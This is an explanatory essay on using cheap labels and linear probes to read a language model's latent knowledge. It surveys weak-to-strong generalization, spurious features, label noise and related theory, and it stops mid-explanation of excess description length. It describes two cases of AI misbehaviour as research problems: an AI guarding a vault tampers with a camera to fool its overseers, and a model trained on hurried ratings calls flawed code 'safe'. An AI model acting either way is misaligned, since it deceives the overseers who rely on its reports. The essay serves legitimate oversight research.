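# Can Cheap Oversight Surface a Model's Latent Knowledge Through Linear Probes?

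## Latent knowledge, linear probes and cheap labels

Latent knowledge is correct information that a language model holds internally, whether or not its output states it. For example, suppose a program checks that a user may open a file, then opens the file a moment later. An attacker can get past the check by swapping the file in between. A language model that has processed thousands of bug reports may well compute something that distinguishes code with this flaw from code without it. But suppose its developers then trained it on ratings from reviewers who worked fast, usually missed the flaw and marked the code "safe". Training rewarded the model for agreeing with them, so it now answers "safe" too.

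Specialists could label thousands of programs properly and the developers could retrain the model, but that would be expensive. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) uses subtly insecure code as an example where good labels would be extremely expensive, especially if the software is unlike code in which people have found flaws before. Reading the better answer from the model's internals would be cheaper.

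### Activations, fine-tuning and probes

A language model breaks a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it, and after the last layer the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate vectors are called the model's activations. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each layer computes 4,096 numbers per token.

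Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a small, specific dataset. It changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer does to the vectors, and therefore changes the activations too. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. A low-rank adapter (often called LoRA) keeps the original weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction to it, so the layer uses W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices and only they are trained. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. This suits someone who wants to make small changes to a model, although a low rank limits only the number of directions in which the correction can act, and it can still be large along those directions.

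A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations and turns it into a yes-or-no prediction:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector at a chosen layer and token, w holds one weight per entry of h, b is a constant, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Geometrically, w is a direction and the probe measures how far h lies along it. A concept is linearly readable if a probe can predict it accurately on examples it wasn't fitted to.

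Two common ways to find w are logistic regression and difference in means. Logistic regression finds the w and b that give the correct labels the highest probability, usually with a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because, with 4,096 entries and only 50 labelled examples, infinitely many choices of w will separate the examples perfectly, most of them by accident. Difference in means sets w to the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative examples. If activations had just two entries, with averages (3, 1) for flawed programs and (1, 1) for sound ones, then w = (2, 0), and b = −4 puts the threshold halfway between. A new program with activation (2.5, 7) scores 2 × 2.5 − 4 = 1, so the probe classifies it as flawed. The 7 doesn't affect the score because both groups have the same average on that entry. Logistic regression can make better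 use of plentiful labels because it accounts for how the entries vary together. Difference in means is less prone to fitting accidental patterns, but w will reflect any average difference between the groups, including length if the flawed programs happen to be longer.

Many probes of truth use contrast pairs, two copies of a prompt that differ only in the answer given, "yes" in one and "no" in the other. In the procedure described in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the experimenter first subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" copies from each "yes" copy, and does the same for the "no" copies. This removes the average effect of the word itself. The truth score is then the difference between the two resulting activations, measured along w.

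Two measures of success come up throughout this literature. One is AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a probe gives three flawed programs scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two sound programs 0.5 and 0.2. It ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, missing only the pair where the flawed program gets 0.4 and the sound one 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a classifier that puts every program on the "flawed" side of its threshold can still have a high AUROC.

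Performance gap recovered is the share of the gap between a weak baseline and a strong ceiling that a method closes. If the weak labeller is 70% accurate, the strong model trained on correct labels reaches 90%, and the method reaches 85%, the method has recovered 15 of 20 points, or 75%. When the gap is small, this ratio can make a small gain look large. For example, a rise from 70% to 71% with a ceiling of 72% counts as 50% recovered.

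### The elicitation problem

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses the general problem with a story about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system contains a predictor, a model that takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. To predict the faked footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, but the people watching can't access that information. Their task is to train a reporter, an extra output attached to the predictor's computation, that truthfully answers questions like "is the diamond still there?"

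Christiano and colleagues argue that training the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, would not favour honesty. On those cases, an honest reporter gives the same answers as one that works out what a person would conclude from the footage, so the trained reporter may not stay honest on hard ones.

Label errors make this worse, which matters for any scheme that relies on cheap labels. A reporter that imitates people reproduces their mistakes, so it fits flawed labels better than an honest reporter can. If an honest reporter needed 10,000 training examples, Christiano and colleagues would be comfortable with an error rate well below one in 10,000, and hurried code reviewers make mistakes far more often than that.

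It is less settled what it would mean for the predictor to "know" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues do not define this formally, but they describe signs that together would make a strong case for knowledge. Two of these signs are that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and that this tracking helps explain why the model does well at its own task. A linear probe by itself can measure only how well a feature tracks the fact.

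*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) has since formalised the worry about reporters, proving that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The theorem rules out only certainty, so it leaves open how often such training goes wrong in practice. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine more than behaviour. When the Alignment Research Center announced a contest for solutions to the 2021 problem, in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the organisers already suspected that better data would not be enough and that a solution would probably have to use the model's internal structure. A linear probe is about the simplest reporter that does this.

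### Evidence that internals can be more accurate than outputs

In an early comparison, *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested two models that are now very old, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They questioned each model directly, by comparing the probabilities it gave to the candidate answers, and also fitted a logistic-regression probe to its final layer. The probe was more accurate on all three datasets, by very uneven margins. With GPT-J, it scored 62.5% against 61.8% for direct questioning on yes-or-no questions drawn from web searches, 88.6% against 84.1% on science exam questions, and 71.0% against 50.4% on true and false factual claims. The last gap is large mainly because the model's direct answers were at chance, and Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt would probably have changed that.

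Liu and colleagues attributed much of the probe's advantage to better calibration. The probe's confidence matched how often it was right, while the model was often confident and wrong on questions where the probe was unsure. Cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were rare except on the factual claims. The comparison also favoured the probe because it had learned from many labelled examples and the model had seen none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers and then asked it directly, it was 6.9% more accurate than the probe on the science questions and 4.0% more accurate on the factual claims, though the probe was still 1.7% more accurate on the yes-or-no questions. Fine-tuning a model and asking it directly may well be the better method where good labels are plentiful, so the case for a probe rests on situations where they are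 scarce.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful test on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B). They used about 1,700 factual questions of four kinds (who is married to whom, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, who wrote a book), chosen because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the true answer if it was not among them. A separate language model then graded every answer.

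The measure of knowledge is the share of answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the incorrect one, where both answer the same question. The scores come either from the model's output probabilities or from a logistic-regression probe on its activations. The scores based on output probabilities included the probability of generating the answer and the probability the model assigns to "correct" when it is shown the answer and asked whether it is right.

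One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model name with a BMW engine. Gemma's sampled answers, plus the true answer, included two correct names and four incorrect ones, which make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect name. Scoring answers by the model's probability of generating them ranked the correct name higher in three of the eight pairs, and asking the model to verify each answer did so in five. The probe did so in all eight, even though the model never produced the full correct answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts.

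The probe beat the best outside score in all twelve combinations of the three models and four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70, and it ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated the true answer.

The practical gain was smaller than those figures suggest. Picking the sample the probe scored highest among the 1,000 raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, while picking the most probable sample gave 22.3%. If the true answer had always been among the candidates, the probe would have reached 32.0%. This probe was also trained on labelled examples, two from each of 2,000 questions. Gekhman and colleagues filtered those questions to keep the tested facts out of the training data, so the probe probably didn't memorise the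 answers, but it could still have learned something about what correct answers look like.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, strengthen that suspicion. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 conclusions, half of which followed from their premises, and asked whether each one did. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%, while a linear probe on layer 18 reached an AUROC of 0.96 on types of argument that its training data left out. Much of this knowledge was already visible in the model's output, where the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.89. The model ranked the conclusions fairly well, but its threshold for "yes" was so low that it accepted all of them. Moving that threshold raised its accuracy to 81% without using its internal activations. In an 8-billion-parameter model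 of the same family, the probe's AUROC advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008.

A misplaced threshold cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because they also compared rankings, which don't change when every score shifts by the same amount. Another result from Villuri and colleagues is a bigger problem for their finding. For answers that models wrote themselves, a classifier that used ten features of the answer text and no activations matched or beat the probes when both were transferred to new data. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces models' knowledge back to their training data, describes the probing literature as consistently finding an "expression gap" between internals and outputs. That seems a fair description of the reported results, but Villuri and colleagues' evidence suggests that sometimes very little of the gap needs a probe to close it.

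### Cheap labels, trusted labels and the two-step proposal

Trusted labels are scarce labels that someone has checked carefully enough to treat as correct, such as those from a specialist's audit of a program. Cheap labels are plentiful but contain many errors. They can come from a hurried rater or a weaker model. Mallen and Belrose, for example, had a model with half a billion parameters label examples for a model sixteen times its size. In their main illustration, a trusted label costs $1 and a cheap one $0.10, in a made-up currency, so $100 buys 100 trusted labels, 1,000 cheap ones, or 50 trusted and 500 cheap.

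They also describe scalable oversight in economic terms, as the problem of lowering the cost of high-quality supervision. Much other work under that name tries to improve the judges, for instance by giving human raters AI assistants. Cheap oversight, meaning supervision that relies mostly on cheap labels, keeps the same judges and tries to get more out of their labels. How well this works depends on the kind of errors in the labels as well as their number. Reviewers' random errors largely cancel out over thousands of programs, but if all the reviewers miss the swapped-file flaw, their labels teach the model a consistent false rule, and more of those labels reinforce it.

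The two-step proposal first fine-tunes the model briefly on the cheap labels, perhaps through a low-rank adapter. It then freezes the model, runs it on a small set of examples with trusted labels, records the activations and fits a linear probe to them. In the code-review case, this might mean 10,000 hurried ratings followed by 50 audited programs. Training on the ratings is meant to make the model represent the safety of code prominently and consistently. The audits then identify the direction in the activations that tracks whether code is safe, rather than whether reviewers rate it as safe. The fine-tuned model's own verdicts are not used for the final answer, because they would carry over the reviewers' blind spot. The approach is plausible, since strong models fine-tuned on a weaker model's labels can end up more accurate than those labels. But for it to surface latent knowledge, five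 claims must all hold.

1. The model holds the answer. If nothing in its training taught it about swapped files, there is nothing for a probe to find. Villuri and colleagues met this case when they asked a model where an ant would end up after a long series of moves on a grid. Output scores and probe were both close to guessing, at 0.54 and 0.58.

2. Training on cheap labels makes the answer readable without replacing it. Fine-tuning changes the activations, and it could write the reviewers' false rule over the better information.

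3. A few trusted labels locate the answer. Fifty programs are very few points in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Gekhman and colleagues found that a probe fitted on 1,000 questions did almost as well as one fitted on 2,000, but 1,000 specialist audits would defeat the purpose.

4. What the labels locate is truth and not a companion of truth. The flawed programs in the audit may also be the longer ones, or the probe may settle on what a reviewer would say.

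5. The reading still tracks the model's belief where nobody can check. Specialists can audit only programs that they understand, and the proposal is most useful for programs that they do not.

The natural test is to hold back some audited programs and measure the probe's AUROC on them. A high score would be encouraging, but it would also occur if fine-tuning had taught the model something new, or if the probe relied on program length and length correlated with flaws in the held-back programs too. The test also can't include programs that nobody can audit.

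## Training on flawed labels can make the right concept easier to read

The proposal's second claim is that training on cheap labels makes the right answer easier to read, even though many of those labels are wrong. Most of the evidence comes from one experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study of how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. The researchers used a small language model in place of the person and a much larger one in place of the superhuman model, on tasks with known answers, so they could check the results.

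### The experiment

All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, trained only to predict text. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The language tasks came from 22 public datasets, with questions such as whether a science answer is correct, whether a review is positive or whether an excuse is valid. Burns and colleagues turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions and balanced the answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

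For each dataset, they fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for half of the examples and had it label the other half. These weak labels were probabilities, such as 0.8 for "yes", and included the supervisor's mistakes. They then trained a larger model, the student, on the weak labels for up to two passes through the data. They decided when to stop early by checking how well the student matched weak labels on held-out examples, so this step used no correct labels. A second copy of the large model, fine-tuned on correct labels, set the performance ceiling.

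Students were nearly always more accurate than their supervisors, but how much more depended heavily on the task. On the language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap. On chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best move, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of it. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, students usually recovered about 10%.

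The experiment on readability used a subset of the language datasets and compared five ways of getting an answer from the large model:

| Training of the large model | What gives the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Probe fitted to weak labels | Below 72% |
| None | Probe fitted to correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuned on weak labels | The model's own output | Below 78% |
| Fine-tuned on weak labels | Probe fitted to correct labels | 78% |
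| Fine-tuned on correct labels | The model's own output | 82% |

Burns and colleagues give exact averages for only three of the five. For the other two, they say that weak labels did worse than correct ones, and that the 78% was noticeably better than the result of fine-tuning on weak labels alone.

The comparison that matters most is between the two probes fitted to correct labels. One read the base model and the other read the model after weak-label training, and the second was six points more accurate. Full fine-tuning on correct labels was ten points better than the first probe, so weak-label training closed

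(78 − 72) / (82 − 72) = 60%

of that gap. Put in terms of mistakes, the probe's errors fell from 28 in every 100 questions to 22, where the ceiling was 18. (This 60% isn't the usual performance gap recovered, because the baseline is a probe with correct labels and not the weak supervisor.)

To answer yes-or-no questions, the student's final layer took weighted sums of its last activations. The probe took a weighted sum of the same activations, so the gap between 78% and the student's own output comes from the final weights. Better weights could therefore correct at least some of the student's mistakes without changing what the model computed beforehand.

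### What the averages leave open

This is good evidence that weak labels can improve a representation, but much weaker evidence that the two-step proposal would work for something like the code audits, because Burns and colleagues weren't trying to limit how many correct labels they used. They don't report how many labels were behind the 78% or describe any limit on the number. With plentiful correct labels, direct fine-tuning does better, at 82%. The proposal works only if the probe does nearly as well with perhaps 50 labels, which this experiment didn't test.

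It also covers only the activations just before the output layer. A middle layer of the base model might have given better than 72%, in which case some of the six-point gain would come from moving information to the last layer, where this probe could read it. Burns and colleagues don't state which model sizes they used here, how many datasets the subset contained, or how much the gain varied across datasets. Given how much their other results varied by task, it seems quite possible that the six-point average combines large gains on some tasks with losses on others.

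The base models may also have seen many of these questions in some form during pretraining, since simple science questions are common online, usually with good answers. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage and warn that it could make knowledge look easier to elicit than it would be for something no person had written down. They partly addressed this with an image experiment. They used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to label pictures, then trained probes with those labels on a newer network that had learned without any labels. The best of these probes reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% for probes trained on correct labels, so it closed 41.5% of the gap between AlexNet and those probes. This eases the concern about leakage, but the network stayed frozen, so the result doesn't show whether training it on weak labels would have improved its activations.

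The weak labels may have mattered less than exposure to relevant text. On the chatbot-preference task, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of conversations and replies, including bad replies, without using the preference labels. Weak-label training then recovered about 10–20% more of the performance gap, even measured against a ceiling that had received the same extra training. Exposure to relevant text without labels can therefore make a concept easier to elicit. People or stronger models had written some of the replies, so the text may have leaked some information. Still, such exposure could account for part of the 78%, and separating its effect from that of the labels requires controls on the training step.

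Independent tests are scarce. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the basic study with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor (Qwen1.5) and an 8-billion-parameter student (Llama 3). The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to do so. EleutherAI also fitted probes to the weak labels, using activations from the middle of the untuned student, and these probes did poorly compared with ordinary weak-label training. That result agrees with the top row of the table, but EleutherAI didn't test the condition of most interest, a probe fitted with correct labels after weak-label training.

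The closest thing to a replication is *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), which compared probes before and after weak-to-strong training and reported that they improved for every language concept it examined. This agrees with the OpenAI result. It doesn't show how few labels would be enough, so the evidence for the full two-step procedure is still mainly an average from 2023, obtained with models that outsiders cannot inspect.

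### Why the output can be worse than the representation

Burns and colleagues link their finding to earlier work on spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but are not what the label means. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) examined what else image classifiers had learned when they gave wrong answers because they relied on such a feature.

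One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the standard training set, only 240 of the 4,795 pictures show a bird against the "wrong" background, so a classifier can do well by using the background alone. To detect this, researchers divide the test pictures into four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background, and report the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst.

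Kirichenko and colleagues made a harsher version in which the training set had no mismatched pictures. A network trained on it scored 38.4% on its worst group, but 94% on pictures of birds on a plain grey background. A network trained only on birds on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%, so the misleading backgrounds had barely reduced the first network's ability to recognise birds. It had learned to recognise both birds and backgrounds, but its last layer gave the backgrounds too much weight.

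Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, closely resembles the second step of the proposal. It freezes the network, takes a small set of examples in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, and fits a new last layer to them by logistic regression. On the standard benchmarks, it matched or beat much more complex methods.

The bird network had already trained on many labelled photographs, so it probably began with useful features for birds. That makes it a fairly good comparison for a proposal about latent knowledge, but it shows existing features surviving bad training rather than becoming more readable. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on Dominoes, a set of images with a simple picture in the top half and a harder one in the bottom half. The top was always a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom was a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck, and it always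 matched the label. In the most extreme version, the top always matched the label too.

Networks trained on that version relied entirely on the top half. When the two halves disagreed, they got every picture in the worst group wrong. Yet a logistic regression fitted to their final features on a balanced set of examples could still identify the bottom half accurately for digits and clothes, though not reliably for cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than a 0 and a 1. When the top half matched the label in only 99% or 95% of the training pictures, the regression could identify the bottom half in all three cases, nearly as accurately as for a network trained without the distraction.

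A few counterexamples in the training data may be enough to make a network learn a harder feature that it might otherwise never learn. Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that Hermann and Lampinen had previously built synthetic datasets in which networks failed to represent some useful features, but they find that such failures are less common than poor outputs would suggest.

Every label in Waterbirds and Dominoes is correct, whereas hurried code reviews can produce wrong labels. When the bird and the background disagree, the label matches the bird, so representing birds always helps the network predict the labels. If reviewers approve code because it looks tidy, their labels match tidiness even when it conflicts with safety, and in those cases representing safety doesn't help the network predict the labels. Kirichenko and colleagues show that useful features can survive when a shortcut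 is available, but not that they survive when the labels match the shortcut instead of the truth.

### A toy example

Both findings fit a model with two coordinates. Suppose one activation, the truth coordinate, averages +0.5 for flawed programs and −0.5 for sound ones, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. A probe that labels every positive value "flawed" is right whenever the noise doesn't push the value across zero, which is 69% of the time. If training moves the averages to +1.5 and −1.5 while the noise stays the same, the same probe is right 93% of the time.

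To achieve this, the earlier layers have to compute the coordinate more accurately, because multiplying it by three would triple the noise too. They might combine evidence already in the base model's other coordinates, or extract information from the program that the base model never did. Either way, the probe's accuracy would rise from 69% to 93%.

We can now add a second coordinate for a cue that reviewers respond to, such as untidy code. It averages +3 for untidy programs and −3 for tidy ones, with independent noise of the same size. If the output layer adds the two coordinates, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. For an untidy program with a flaw, cue and truth agree, so the total averages 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 and the output is right 99.9% of the time. For a tidy program with a flaw, the total averages 1.5 − 3 = −1.5 and the output is right only about 14% of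 the time. A refitted probe that gives the cue no weight is right 93% of the time on both kinds of program.

That improvement would be hard to see in an ordinary test. If cue and truth conflict in 5% of programs, the original output is right 95.7% of the time overall, compared with 93.3% for the refitted probe. But the probe is much more accurate on the programs where cue and truth conflict, which are the ones anyone would want it for.

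The examples used for refitting matter just as much. Suppose the trusted set contains no conflicts, because every audited program with a flaw happens to be untidy. Difference in means would then give the cue twice the weight of the truth, because the cue's averages are twice as far apart. The resulting probe would be right in only about 2% of conflicts, worse than the output it was meant to correct. Kirichenko and colleagues avoided this by using balanced sets, which they could build because they knew what the spurious feature was. An auditor who doesn't know what misled the reviewers can't balance the set deliberately, and a random sample of 50 programs from this toy world would contain only two or three conflicts on average.

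### When the student copies its supervisor

In the toy example, training strengthens the truth coordinate by assumption. Whether real training does so depends on the errors in the labels. A little algebra shows why. Write the correct label as y and the cheap label as ỹ, each either +1 or −1. At the start of training, when a classifier has no preference between the answers, each example pulls its weights in the direction ỹh, where h is the activation vector. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong at random, the average pull is

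E[ỹh] = (1 − 2e) E[yh]

When 20% of the labels are wrong, the pull is 60% as strong as with correct labels and in exactly the same direction. More data can make up for the weaker pull.

Reviewers who judge only by tidiness, and are also wrong 20% of the time, affect training differently. With the coordinates at their values before training, correct labels would pull the truth weight by 0.5 and the cue weight by 1.8. Random errors reduce these pulls to 0.3 and about 1.1. The tidiness-based labels also pull the truth weight by 0.3, because tidiness and safety usually go together, but they pull the cue weight by 3. So these labels also strengthen the truth at first, but they strengthen the cue much faster. Later, as the model learns to predict the labels from tidiness alone, training does less and less to preserve the truth.

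Burns and colleagues saw a similar sequence in their students. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy, measured against correct labels, often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point recovered 15 percentage points more of the performance gap than training to the end, but finding that point requires correct labels. This is a reason to keep the first step of the proposal brief, though the best stopping point for the student's output may not be the best one for a probe.

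Burns and colleagues also varied the type of error while keeping the error rate fixed. In one experiment, they took activations for science questions from a medium-sized model and fitted the supervisor to only some of the numbers in each activation vector. The student used all of the numbers, so it could reproduce the supervisor perfectly, and it barely improved on the supervisor's accuracy. When they replaced the supervisor's labels with equally inaccurate ones whose errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

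In an extreme version with whole language models, Burns and colleagues added a sentence with the weak supervisor's answer to every prompt, which made copying trivial. The average performance gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. This is worrying for cheap human labels, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a hurried person would say. Burns and colleagues regard this potential ease of imitating people as a serious difference between their experiments and the problem they ultimately want to solve. In their main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, which is encouraging. But those mistakes came from small models, which the students' pretraining had not prepared them to imitate.

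These experiments measured the students' answers. Burns and colleagues didn't report fitting a probe with correct labels to the students that copied, so the correct answer might have remained readable in their activations. Whether the proposal can work when human errors are systematic depends on the correct answer staying readable, and the Waterbirds results give some reason for hope.

There are also ways to discourage copying without trusted labels. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own current answer, even when the weak label disagrees:

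L = (1 − α) CE(f, w) + α CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's prediction, f̂ is that prediction rounded to yes or no, w is the weak label, and CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a prediction that differs from its target. The weight α rises during the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. EleutherAI found at most a small benefit at the scale of its own models. Results improved on 16 of 21 datasets, which is weak statistical evidence of any effect. The method also rounds predictions so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which suits balanced test questions better than code in which flaws are rare. Even so, someone with cheap labels and a very large model should probably try it before concluding they need a probe.

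### Networks that memorise wrong labels

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the correct classes often remain in a network's activations even after it has learned to reproduce nearly all of its bad training labels. They randomly changed labels in standard image datasets and trained each network until it fitted the altered labels almost perfectly or had made 500 passes through the data. Then they tested the networks on new images with correct labels.

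A network trained on handwritten digits with about 72% of the labels changed was 34% accurate on new digits, while a classifier that read its later layers was over 80% accurate. Another network, trained on pictures of clothing with the same proportion of wrong labels, was 25% accurate, while a classifier that read one of its layers was about 75% accurate. The classifiers used the same corrupted labels as the networks. For each class, the method finds the subspace that contains most of the variation in its examples' activations, then assigns a new image to the class whose subspace is closest in angle. Random mislabelling adds images from every other class to each group, but no single wrong class dominates, so the correct class can still shape the subspace.

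Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) prove in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* that this classifier isn't a linear probe, because its scores depend on squares of the activations. They built a linear alternative that represents each class by a single direction, and it often did even better, especially when most labels were wrong. Copying those directions into the last layer made many of the networks more accurate without further training. As in the Waterbirds experiments, the last layer's weights caused much of the failure.

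Ordinary logistic regression, fitted to the same corrupted labels, did worse. In most of the networks, the logistic-regression probe on at least one layer lost accuracy along with the network as training went on. Ketha and Ramaswamy suspect this is because logistic regression is optimized to predict the corrupted labels, while their methods only describe how each class is laid out. For the two-step proposal, this is a reason not to fit the final probe to the cheap labels again. When Ketha and Ramaswamy fitted their original classifier to correct labels instead, it usually became much more accurate.

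The timing again supports brief training. The network's accuracy and the probes' accuracy usually rose together early on and peaked at about the same time. Afterwards, the network's accuracy fell sharply, while that of the best probes fell less. Stopping the digit network at its best point would have given over 90% accuracy even with 72% of the labels wrong, which is hard for a probe on the fully trained network to beat.

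Two of their results make it harder to attribute the probes' accuracy to training. When every training label was random, the network could learn nothing about the digits from the labels, yet a classifier fitted afterwards with correct labels still reached 95%. In a few cases with many wrong labels, probes did better on a network with random weights than on the trained one. Handwritten digits are so easy to tell apart that they remain readable even after passing through random layers. Training did help at lower error rates, where probes consistently did better on the trained networks, but high accuracy alone doesn't show that training helped.

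In ResNet-18, the most modern network in the study, the most useful information was in early layers. No probe on its later layers did better than the network's own output, so refitting the last layer couldn't help. If language models behave similarly, a probe at the end of the network might miss information that a probe on an earlier layer would find. Ketha and Ramaswamy didn't test transformers, the type of network used in language models, and their labels were wrong at random, which is the least harmful type of error. They showed that extensive training on wrong labels doesn't always erase information about the right classes, but their results provide little evidence about labels that are wrong in a consistent way.

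### What theory adds

Mathematical work on weak supervision helps explain why a strong model can outperform the weak model that labeled its training data. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) studies a simplified setting that covers both linear probes and a common approximation of fine-tuning. The two models have different features, and the direction that determines the correct answer is more prominent in the strong model's features. Under suitable assumptions, the strong model can learn the task even when the weak labels are almost indistinguishable from guesses, and even though it could imitate those labels perfectly. It needs a very large number of weak labels to do this.

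The result is easier to understand if the label errors are random. If labels are right 51% of the time, then among 10,000 labels the right ones outnumber the wrong ones by about 200, with a standard deviation of about 100. Among a million, the surplus is about 20,000 and the standard deviation about 1,000. The signal grows in proportion to the number of labels, while the noise grows in proportion to its square root. A strong model can take advantage of this if the weak model's mistakes look close to random in the strong model's richer features. If the mistakes correlate with a prominent feature instead, their effect grows as fast as the signal.

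*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes this in terms of how the two models' representations overlap. It divides each model's representation into the main directions, along which the model can easily learn, and everything else. How much the student loses by learning from weak labels depends on the part of the task that lies within the student's main directions but outside the supervisor's. The loss is therefore concentrated in what the student could learn but the supervisor couldn't, which is where people trying to elicit latent knowledge would most want the student to do well. On this account, a reviewer who never notices swapped-file flaws gives the model no useful guidance about them, so the trusted labels would have to provide it.

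Both analyses mostly treat the features as given, so they account for improved outputs more directly than for the jump from 72% to 78%, where the features changed. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) comes closer because it studies a student that learns its features by gradient descent on a weak model's labels. But that student starts from random weights, so it has no earlier knowledge to surface and must learn whatever it ends up representing during this training.

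In the first two analyses, by contrast, how much the student gains from weak labels depends on the features it already has. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) provides some evidence for this from language models. It applied weak-to-strong training to checkpoints saved at successive points in pretraining, using two datasets of human and AI preferences about chatbot replies. It then measured the accuracy of each resulting model and of a linear probe on its last layer. Both rose steeply over the early checkpoints and then levelled off, as we would expect if readable features make weak supervision work. But almost any measure of ability improves early in pretraining, so the fact that these two rose together is fairly weak evidence that one causes the other.

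## Whether the training reveals knowledge or adds it

In the OpenAI experiment, training on weak labels raised a probe's accuracy from 72% to 78%. If the model already computed the distinction, training could have revealed this knowledge by making it easier to read. The labels could also have added knowledge by supplying a rule or fact that the model lacked.

For the code audits, it matters a great deal whether the training revealed knowledge or added it. A model that learned about flaws from hurried reviews will probably do badly on the flaws that hurried reviewers miss, which are the ones the probe is meant to find. Knowledge from pretraining could cover those flaws.

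The probe's accuracy can't show whether training revealed knowledge or added it. Suppose its AUROC on code safety rises from 0.70 to 0.90. The base model may have represented the flaws faintly, with training strengthening the signal. Or it may have represented only untidiness, which often accompanies flaws, and learned about the flaws themselves from the reviews that identified them. The probe reads only the trained model's activations, which could be the same in both cases.

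Some cases fall between revealing knowledge and adding it. Suppose a program is unsafe when exactly one of two functions locks a file, and safe when both do or neither does. The base model has one activation for each function, +1 if it locks the file and −1 if it doesn't. If the four combinations are equally common, no weighted sum of the two activations ranks unsafe programs above safe ones more often than chance. If fine-tuning added their product as a third activation, a linear probe could separate unsafe programs from safe ones perfectly. The base model already represented what each function does but had never combined the two facts, so whether it "knew" about the flaw is partly a matter of definition. It helps to ask how much the training data had to contribute.

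### Counting what the labels contribute

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure whether training reveals knowledge or adds it. Excess description length (EDL) is the number of bits of useful information that a model takes from its training labels.

It starts from the ordinary training loss. If a model gives probability p to the label that turns out to be right, its loss is −log₂ p bits. A label that the model considered 50% likely costs 1 bit, and one that it considered 90% likely costs 0.152 bits. The calculation goes as follows:

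1. Show the model the first training example and record its loss, then update the model on that example.
2. Do the same for each remaining example, always recording the loss before the update.
3. Finish training, with more passes through the data if necessary. Only losses from the first pass count.
4. Measure the final model's average loss on new examples, multiply it by the number of training examples n, and subtract the result from the sum of the recorded losses.

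EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

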